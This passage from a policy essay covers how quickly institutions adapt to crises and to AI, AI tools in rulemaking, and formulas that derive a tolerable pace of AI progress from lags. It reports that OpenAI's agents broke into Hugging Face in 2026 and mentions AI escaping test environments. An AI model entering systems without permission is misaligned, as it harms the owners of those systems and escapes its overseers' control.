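| Scientists publish the Covid virus's genome, January 2020 | First US vaccine authorization, December 2020 | 11 months | Years of research on related viruses |
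| World Health Organization declares a pandemic, March 2020 | CARES Act, with income support for Americans | 16 days | Tax records and state unemployment offices |
| Hackers shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, May 2021 | Order to pipeline operators to report cyberattacks | 3 weeks | An agency with power over pipeline security |

The Covid responses depended heavily on earlier work. Researchers studying a related virus had already found a way to stabilize the protein that most of the vaccines used, and Moderna began testing its vaccine on people about nine weeks after the Covid virus's genome was published. The CARES Act sent most adults up to $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Legislators chose a flat weekly sum partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage.

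The Colonial attack shortened the decision lag, but a crisis may not shorten the effect lag. Congress passed a broader law on reporting cyberattacks ten months after the attack, but left the details to an agency rule that was still unfinished years later, at the end of 2025.

### Disasters that changed little

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The cause was visible and a draft bill to extend background checks for gun buyers was ready four months later, but organized opposition kept it to 54 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a shooting at another school, in Uvalde, Texas.

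Other disasters led to equally little. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general data security law. The sugar dust explosion in Georgia did not lead to a dust rule either.

Histories of regulation tend to miss such cases because they start from a law and look for the event behind it. To find out how often crises speed up adaptation, a researcher would have to list disasters first and then check what followed each one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland came closer to this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared several kinds of disaster. He found that earthquakes prompted more policy debate in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organized and had proposals to offer.

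### The price of hurry

The economist Peter Ganong and his colleagues estimated that, because the $600 was a flat amount, 76 percent of unemployed people eligible for regular benefits received more than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment payments. Those losses were large, but a careful program that began paying in 2022 would not have helped people when they lost their jobs in April 2020.

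A bill drafted before a crisis can also address a different problem from the one the crisis exposed. Kefauver had begun his inquiry in 1959 because he thought drugs cost too much. His bill lost most of its price measures, and the law's main new requirement was proof that a drug works, even though thalidomide's problem was safety. The requirement still proved valuable, and many countries have copied it.

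The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a less encouraging case. It included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. The government used one section to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorize this.

The bigger problem with relying on crises is that people have to survive the first one and have time to respond. FDA inspectors recovered nearly 98 percent of the elixir because it was in bottles and druggists had sales records. Nobody could recall an AI model that thousands of people had already copied. If the damage from a self-spreading program doubled every month, it would grow about 360-fold in the eight and a half months that the 1938 act took to pass. The damage might level off long before that, but a legislature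 would be unwise to count on it.

### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the bill (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). On 3 September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on another bipartisan bill, which would set security standards for agents.

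Members of Congress noticed the problem almost at once but had not passed a law about it by early December. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that the federal proposals had "yet to become law". The White House accord came ten weeks after the disclosure, but it is voluntary.

President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies to the recent breaches, although Axios reported that the investigation began before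 OpenAI's disclosure.

Older laws may produce something binding sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group asked for an injunction to keep the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". An injunction would bind only OpenAI. State AI laws seem to be of limited use here. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the attacks exposed gaps in those laws, which leaves regulators to rely on consumer protection law and lawsuits.

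The comparison with 1937 helps explain the result. The cause was just as clear, since OpenAI admitted what its agents had done. But nobody died, and most voters had never used Hugging Face. The draft bills were also much newer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill on frontier models only in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was still rewriting their joint bill, the Frontier Act, and might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Legislators had not settled whether a federal law should override state ones. The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the department would need the new bills to give it the power to block a dangerous model.

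The same department can move quickly where it already has authority. Lau and colleagues describe a scandal that began on 29 October over Nvidia's links to a customer accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. On 16 November, 18 days later, the department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centers. The scandal may not have been the only reason for the rule, but the speed suggests that AI agents lack binding rules more because legal authority and political will are missing than because rulemaking is slow.

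Voters have also acted, mostly against data centers, which they can see. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The ballot measures may protect a town's water and electricity, but they wouldn't stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

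Four and a half months is too soon to call the response a failure. If Congress moved as fast as it did on the 1938 act, it would pass a law in early April 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI and rates the SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, as the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the act passed, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in April 2027, those measures would begin in October 2028, about 27 months after the attack.

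In September, three state legislators who wrote AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification, because progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to find out quickly what went wrong after an incident and advise Congress. The caucus could shorten the recognition lag, but that lag was already short in this case.

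### Waiting for new people

Public opinion can change even if no adult changes her mind, as the demographer Norman Ryder explained in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965). As older cohorts (groups of people born in the same period) die, younger ones who grew up in different conditions replace them, and the average view shifts toward that of the younger cohorts.

If new adults replace a share *r* of the adult population each year, and their support for some policy is *g* percentage points higher than that of the people who die, average support rises by *r* × *g* points a year. Suppose 2 percent of adults are new each year, and 70 percent of them support the policy, compared with 40 percent of those who die. Support then rises by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year, so a ten-point rise takes about 17 years. In the United States, roughly 4 million people turn 18 each year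 in a population of about 265 million adults. That is about 1.5 percent, and at that rate the same rise would take 22 years.

The process also stops eventually unless each new cohort keeps differing from the one it replaces. If 40 percent of people born before a certain year support the policy and 70 percent of those born later do, support rises at the faster rate for 50 years and then levels off, 30 points higher.

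How much this matters depends on how often adults change their views for good. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) tested this with a US survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. If people make lasting changes to their opinions, their second answer should predict their third much better than their first does. If they have settled opinions and their answers vary only temporarily, the first and second should predict the third about equally well. Across 183 questions on attitudes and behavior, the results fit settled opinions better, and most changes didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

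Same-sex marriage was one of those issues. Support in the US General Social Survey rose from about 12 percent in 1988 to about 46 percent in 2010, a gain of 34 points in 22 years. The 30-point gap in the example would have produced a gain of only 13 points in that time. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise came from people changing their minds. AI has become a high-profile issue too, so adults' opinions of it may be less fixed than their opinions on most subjects.

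Experts may be harder to persuade, if the physicist Max Planck was right that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied research fields after the early deaths of 452 leading life scientists. The scientists' former collaborators published about a fifth less in the field, while outsiders published about 8 percent more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had controlled journals or grants, so outsiders had perhaps stayed away out of deference. The study doesn't show that anyone had been defending a wrong theory, and an 8 percent rise is modest for a field that has just lost its leading figure.

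### Adaptations that can do without them

At 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83 percent of voters had opposed the change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and the government spent four years moving signs, rebuilding junctions and telling people what to do. The switch didn't require a new generation of drivers, or even the support of existing ones.

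Work can change almost as quickly. Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days from home in 2019 and roughly 60 percent in the spring of 2020, according to economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. By 2023 the share had settled at a little under 30 percent. The technology had existed for years, but managers who had resisted remote work organized it within weeks once they had no choice.

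Most rules people want for AI resemble the Swedish case. Existing officials can license a model, inspect a company or require incident reports if they have the staff and the legal power. Changes that depend on people entering or leaving jobs are slower. Employment shifts between occupations largely as young people enter the workforce, and federal judges serve for life. Supreme Court justices who have left since 1970 served about 26 years on average, so a court of nine gains a new member about every three years.

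If lawmakers had to grow up with AI to govern it well, the wait would last decades. The median member of the US House is about 57 years old, and a child who was ten in 2026 will reach that age in 2073. Voters can replace representatives much sooner, and in November 2026 they gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Habits that people learn in childhood, such as knowing when to distrust a friendly chatbot, may still need a new generation. It is too early to know whether children are learning these habits or could teach them to their parents.

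## Whether AI can speed up the institutions that govern it

If governments could make good rules several times faster, there would be less reason to slow AI down. AI itself might help, because officials spend much of their time reading, summarizing and drafting, which language models do quickly.

In his June 2026 essay on policy, written three months before he called for slower development, Amodei worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. He hoped that a coalition across parties would get policies adopted "much faster than usual". His most detailed proposal concerns medicine, where a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He wants drug agencies to decide now what proof they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of slow tests, such as toxicity tests on several animal species, so that they can switch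 as soon as the predictions are good enough. This would speed up the approval of things AI helps to invent, but he does not propose that AI write the rules for AI.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call for AI policy advisers, forecasters and tutors for politicians. They also suggest that AI negotiators could find a deal between rivals and then forget the secrets each side had told them. But they concede that good decisions would still be "bottlenecked by the speed of human brains and pace of institutional schedules". New treaties could take years to negotiate even with superintelligent advice, and politicians who choose advisers for their loyalty may not listen to an AI that disagrees with them.

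### Sorting public comments in hours

The best-measured government use of AI in policymaking is analyzing responses to public consultations. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Analyzing a single consultation by hand can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Consult, a tool built by the government's AI unit, finds common themes in the responses and lets officials revise the list. A language model then labels each response with the themes it contains.

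Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked its labels and left them unchanged for 60 percent of responses. The tool's average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.76 out of 1. For a single response the score is:

2*c* / (2*c* + *w* + *m*)

Here *c* is the number of correct labels, *w* the number of wrong ones and *m* the number missed. If Consult finds themes A and B where an official finds A, B and C, it scores 4/5, or 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other, so Consult was nearly as consistent with an official as a second person would be.

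The developers were evaluating their own tool, though, and the officials saw its labels before choosing theirs, which may have made them more likely to agree. The officials also marked 14 percent of responses as containing some other theme, partly because the list had left out points they thought important. Consult rarely detected such gaps. Officials took a median of 23 seconds to check a response, but they found settling the list of themes beforehand slow and demanding.

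Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they presumably checked only a sample. The government says Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

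Consult saved a lot of sorting, but the Independent Water Commission, which ran the review, still had to give people time to respond. Its call for evidence was open for about eight weeks, from 27 February to 23 April 2025. If sorting the responses by hand would have taken another eight weeks, Consult cut the process from 16 weeks to about eight, and even instant software could not have cut it much further. The government's larger claim, that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of work a year, is a projection.

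### Drafts in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation has more ambitious plans but has offered less evidence. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing.

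These were goals, and the only rule ProPublica identified as drafted with AI was still unpublished. At the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text. Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough". The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch mistakes. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the deputy secretary said in July that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest tens of thousands of comments, but this too was an announcement rather than an evaluation.

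AI may even have slowed Congress down. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, now receives drafts that congressional staff and lobbyists wrote with ChatGPT or Claude. One person familiar with the work told Politico that fixing these drafts takes the lawyers longer than writing a bill from scratch, according to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026). For example, a draft might define "state" as one of the fifty states and so accidentally exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal program.

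Politico's evidence comes from interviews with eight current and former officials, and nobody seems to have timed the work. According to MixNews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026), the office's 61 lawyers received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, 72 percent more than two years earlier. AI may not have caused the increase. The lawyers have had more success with a specialized tool that shows how a bill would change existing law. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* explains that the tool returns an error when it cannot determine where a change belongs, whereas a chatbot might guess.

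In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The *Financial Times* reported the government's forecast that lawmaking would become 70 percent faster. A law that used to take four years would then take about 14 months if the time falls by 70 percent, or about 28 months if the speed rises by 70 percent. The Emirates also have fewer political delays to begin with, because their partly elected federal council can only advise on laws.

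### Clearing court backlogs

Courts have used AI mostly for repetitive cases. Prosecutors in Buenos Aires used a system called Prometea to draft routine legal opinions, and its developers reported that an office could handle about 490 cases a month instead of 130. In Stuttgart, a tool called OLGA helped judges sort thousands of similar lawsuits over diesel emissions. IBM, which built OLGA, says the tool cut processing time by more than half. Both figures come from developers with an interest in their tools' success. Such tools would help less with the first lawsuit over a new kind of AI harm, because they would have few earlier rulings to draw on.

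Nearly 80,000 criminal cases were waiting in the Crown Court of England and Wales in September 2025. AI could transcribe hearings and summarize evidence, but a jury trial still needs a judge, lawyers, jurors and witnesses available on the same day. AI's mistakes can also take up court time. In October 2025, two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare error-filled rulings, which the judges had to withdraw or replace.

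### What a tenfold speed-up leaves

Amdahl's law makes it possible to calculate how much these tools could achieve. If a rule takes *T* years, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the new time is:

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a rule takes four years to make, and drafting and analysis take up two of them. If AI does that work ten times as fast, it takes 0.2 years, but the other two years remain, so the rule takes 2.2 years.

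| Share of a four-year rule that AI speeds up | Total time if that share is ten times as fast | Total time if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 50 percent | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 75 percent | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 90 percent | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

Once AI makes its part of the process ten times as fast, making that part faster still hardly helps. The share of the process that AI can speed up matters much more, and nobody has measured that share for real rules. In GAO's 2009 sample, more than half the time passed before the agency published a proposal, but some of that time may have gone into collecting data or waiting for leaders to make the rule a priority.

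American rulemaking procedure also requires at least ten months or so for public comment, White House reviews and the final waiting period. If AI did the other 38 months of work on a four-year rule ten times as fast, that work would take about four months, and the whole rule would take about 14. The government could shorten the required ten months only by giving up some scrutiny.

Legislation is harder to speed up because much of the delay comes from disagreement. Faster drafting would not have made European governments agree much sooner on the EU's privacy law. Elections happen on fixed dates, companies sue over rules they dislike, and officials may need years of experience with a tool before they trust it with anything important.

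Speeding up an early step can even slow a later one. Suppose an agency drafts 10 rules a year and its lawyers can check 12. If AI triples the drafts to 30, then 18 unchecked drafts pile up every year.

Even so, cutting the time to make a rule from 4 years to 2.2 would be a large gain. If AI capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, the cut would reduce growth during rulemaking as much as slowing AI to 55 percent of its present rate. A government could therefore use faster rulemaking in place of some pacing. But if AI's growth rate then doubled, the agency would be slightly further behind than when it started, and it would already have made the easiest cuts.

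### Finding agreement with a machine

Some disagreement comes from people misunderstanding each other, and AI might help with that. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine.

Small groups of people in Britain each wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the statements that did best. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

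Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population. However, the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

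The participants also had little at stake. Ted Cruz objected to the substance of Mark Warner's AI bill, and he could use his vote as leverage in the next round of bargaining. A mediator might find wording that both senators could accept, but only if they wanted a deal. The method seems better suited to earlier stages, when a legislature wants to know which compromises the public would tolerate.

### Flooded agencies and overturned rules

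AI can also give institutions more work. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes American agencies inundated with AI-generated replies when they ask companies about possible purchases. People could flood public comment periods in the same way. Even before modern chatbots existed, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

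The main reply is that in American rulemaking, an agency has to answer significant arguments however many people make them, and software can group a million copies of the same argument. This works less well in a system that counts opinions. Consult's developers call the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations, and a flood of fake responses would distort that ranking. Agencies could verify who is commenting or stop counting responses, but somebody would still have to check each claim in fluent comments that cite invented evidence.

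Errors could also lead a court to overturn an agency's rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn of this risk for rules made with AI. A May 2026 ruling on canceled grants suggests how courts might treat such cases. Two staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency had asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of humanities grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the government used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the government tried to distance itself from the answers, but the court treated them as the government's own.

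The court ruled that the government had canceled grants for unconstitutional reasons. The ruling does not stop agencies from using AI. Ascher thinks language models could help by reviewing research or looking for weaknesses in a draft, as long as officials can check the results.

Whether the legal risk is worth taking depends on how much time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the time to write a rule from four years to 2.2, and losing in court adds two years of litigation plus another 2.2 to write the rule again. The agency still saves time on average unless AI raises the chance of losing by more than 43 percentage points (1.8/4.2). If AI saves only three months of drafting, the limit falls to about 4 points (0.25/5.75). An agency that uses AI only to write faster should accept very little extra risk.

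### Tools made by the companies under regulation

The Senate and House let their staff use ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and the House has also approved Claude, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT as Congress Ramps Up AI Use*. All four come from companies that Congress may decide to regulate. The rules forbid staff from using AI to finalize legislation, but most of the staffers *The Washington Post* interviewed did not know the rules.

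A company could benefit from even a subtle bias in its model. If the model tended to describe licensing as costly and voluntary standards as practical, thousands of briefing notes could lean the same way, and staff might not notice. Officials may also lose the expertise they need to disagree. According to Engadget, staff who draft bills with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply.

Legislators have long relied on industry lobbyists for ready-made bills, but they know whom a lobbyist works for and expect a slant, whereas a chatbot can seem neutral. Governments could ask models from rival companies the same question, or run freely downloadable models on their own computers. They could also test a model for bias by giving it two copies of a draft rule, one restricting its developer and the other restricting a competitor, and comparing its advice. But rival companies might all benefit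 from weak regulation, so agencies would still need some experts who could write an AI rule without help.

Amodei recognizes a related imbalance between the state and its citizens. He suggests that anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That would be fairer, but it could produce more and longer legal challenges, which would use up some of the time the government had saved.

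### Speed and consent

People may be less willing to obey a rule if they think nobody listened to them. In a survey of about 1,600 Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's views on whether the authorities were legitimate were a better predictor of whether they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment. Those views depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly. A government that wrote a rule in 20 minutes and had AI read the objections might save a year, but then spend more than a year fighting people who refused to comply.

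AI could also help agencies consider public comments more fully. An agency with 50,000 letters and ten analysts may skim most of them, while software can at least sort every one. In the water review, the team used Consult but also read stakeholders' responses by hand. That was sensible, because an environmental group's long technical submission needs close reading, but members of the public may reasonably ask why a machine did most of the reading of their comments. An agency could show each person how it had classified their comment and let them correct it. It could also keep the full comment period and try to save time in the months when a draft is waiting for someone to read it.

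## Turning observed lags into a target rate of AI progress

AI tools might shorten institutional lags but are unlikely to remove them, so a government that wants to keep AI from outpacing its institutions still needs a target rate of AI progress. To convert a lag in months into a growth rate for AI, someone has to decide how much AI may change while a rule is being made. The conversion below is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

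### From a lag to a doubling time

Let *L* be the adaptation lag in months. Let *M* be the tolerated growth factor, the multiple by which AI capability may grow during one lag before the institutional response is obsolete on arrival. If capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during the lag. That factor must not exceed *M*, which means that *L*/*D* must not exceed log₂(*M*), the number of doublings it takes to grow *M*-fold. The shortest tolerable doubling time is therefore:

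*D* = *L* / log₂(*M*)

Suppose a rule takes 48 months to make and stays useful until AI is ten times as capable. Tenfold growth takes 3.32 doublings, so each doubling has to last at least 14.4 months if the rule is to be useful when it is finished. If the rule took only 12 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months would be acceptable. That is close to the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, so under these assumptions the government would have no reason to slow AI down. Under the same assumptions, a government that needed 48 months would have to cut the growth rate by about three quarters.

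The table gives the shortest tolerable doubling time, in months, for each of four lags. The last column shows how much capability would grow during each lag if it doubled every four months.

| Lag | Roughly how long it took | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 100 | Growth at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | China's first rules for generative AI, from ChatGPT's release to application | 9.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.8-fold |
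| 12 months | A routine US federal rule | 12.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 8-fold |
| 48 months | A significant US federal rule, from the start of work | 48.0 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 4,096-fold |
| 84 months | The EU's privacy law or an average OSHA standard | 84.0 | 25.3 | 12.6 | 2.1 million-fold |

The answers range from 1.4 months to seven years. If AI now doubles every four months, eight of the twelve combinations of lag and growth factor imply a slowdown. Someone who wanted a particular answer could easily choose a pair to support it.

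The required doubling time is more sensitive to the lag *L* than to the growth factor *M*. Doubling *L* doubles the required doubling time, and *M* has to be squared to offset this. A government that took eight years to adapt instead of four could keep up with the same pace of AI progress only if its rules still worked after hundredfold growth instead of tenfold.

### How much growth a rule can survive

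A duty to report serious accidents might still work when models are a thousand times as capable, but a rule that names particular safety tests could be useless after capabilities have doubled once or twice. *M* therefore depends on how legislators write the rule, and making a rule durable can help as much as adopting it quickly.

Past rules offer little help in estimating *M*. For example, the EU's draft AI Act had a gap concerning models with many uses, which ChatGPT exposed 19 months after the European Commission proposed the act. The time horizon would have grown about 6.6-fold in those months at the seven-month doubling time that METR first estimated, but it does not measure how many uses a model has.

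A growth factor of 10 is about one year of progress at the recent rate, so with a 48-month lag, that progress would have to take four years under the formula. The same approach can be applied to the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. The index has recently risen by about 14 to 20 points a year, so allowing one year's progress per 48-month lag would limit it to 3.5 to 5 points a year.

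The formula limits only the rate of progress. If capability may grow tenfold during each lag, it may grow 10,000-fold over four lags. Using the formula means assuming that institutions can absorb the last tenfold increase as well as the first. Anyone who thinks AI becomes uncontrollable at a certain level of capability also needs a limit on that level.

### Learning by waiting

Economists have asked how fast society should adopt a risky technology, but none of their models starts from the lags of actual institutions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

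Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. On the right, *μ* is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector is stuck with it. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *d* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. (This version assumes that the new technology suits every sector equally well.)

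In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology is initially given a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, in which case a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. That estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Sectors adopt the technology in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

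If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 in the slower case and $500 in the faster one. This result holds only if damages exceed the technology's output. When damages are small, faster growth favors faster adoption.

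Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs for illustration and acknowledge huge uncertainty about them, so neither 40 nor 60 years is a forecast for AI. Waiting also sacrifices little in their example because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and is only about 27 percent better after 40 years in the slower case. If it were twice as good from the start, about a quarter of the sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula. The model also concerns the use of a technology, not its development, so it could support keeping AI out of dangerous sectors while developers kept building better models.

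### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which society discovers harms only by using the technology.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 35 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. A government that could never learn whether the technology was harmful would reject it, because the expected damage of 1.05 exceeds the benefit. But if full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile. The government accepts an expected loss of 0.05 in the first period for a 65 percent chance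 of gaining 1 in the second. The expected net gain is 0.60 if later benefits count as much as earlier ones.

If nobody can stop using the technology once they have adopted it, full adoption has an expected value of −0.10. Suppose instead that half the economy tries it first, with a 50 percent chance of exposing any harm, and the other half adopts it only if no harm appears. The expected value rises to +0.10, even though the first half still cannot stop.

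Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption if adoption can be reversed. If it can't, learning by doing makes an optimistic government more cautious, but can lead a moderately pessimistic one to begin a limited trial. Both situations occur with AI, since a company can withdraw a chatbot but not a model that people have downloaded. Gans also notes that laboratories may miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm could look harmless in the short term but change behavior more broadly once it is in use.

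The conversion formula ignores learning by doing because it treats the whole lag as calendar time. Suppose instead that people recognize a harm only after capability has doubled *n* times, and that deciding on a response and putting it into effect then takes *C* months. The shortest tolerable doubling time becomes:

*D* = *C* / (log₂(*M*) − *n*)

With *C* at 36 months and *M* at 10, the minimum doubling time is 10.8 months if people recognize the harm at once, 15.5 months if recognition takes one doubling, and 27.2 months if it takes two. If recognition takes four doublings, the rule is obsolete before anyone starts writing it, at any pace of progress, and only closer monitoring or a more durable rule would help.

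### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up helps society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. The firm and the regulator learn which it is as the technology grows and as time passes, but the firm may know more. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

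The regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology at each date if she controlled it herself, and makes that level the cap. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but it may not exceed the cap. The speed limit is adaptive because the cap for each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy:

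- No other policy gives society a better worst-case result across all the things the firm might know and all the degrees of risk-taking the model allows. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than the path she would have chosen herself. If the firm knows more and stays below the cap, it has found a reason for caution, and a reason that persuades a risk-loving firm should satisfy society too.
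- If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to rewrite halfway through. A tax that penalized a firm for approaching the cap, for example, could make it stop too early, and the regulator would then want to drop the tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider an extension that is close to the case for pacing AI by institutions. They assume that a bad technology can become good over time, as legislators write rules or researchers find safeguards, and that harms are at least as hard to fix at larger scales. Waiting then gives society time to reduce the harm as well as learn about it. They report that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, with a cap that accounts for these improvements.

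An observed lag could in principle be used to estimate the speed of that improvement. If institutions take 48 months on average to make a technology safe, and have the same chance of succeeding each month until they do, they have a 22 percent chance of succeeding within one year and a 63 percent chance within four. For real institutions, that monthly chance is far from constant.

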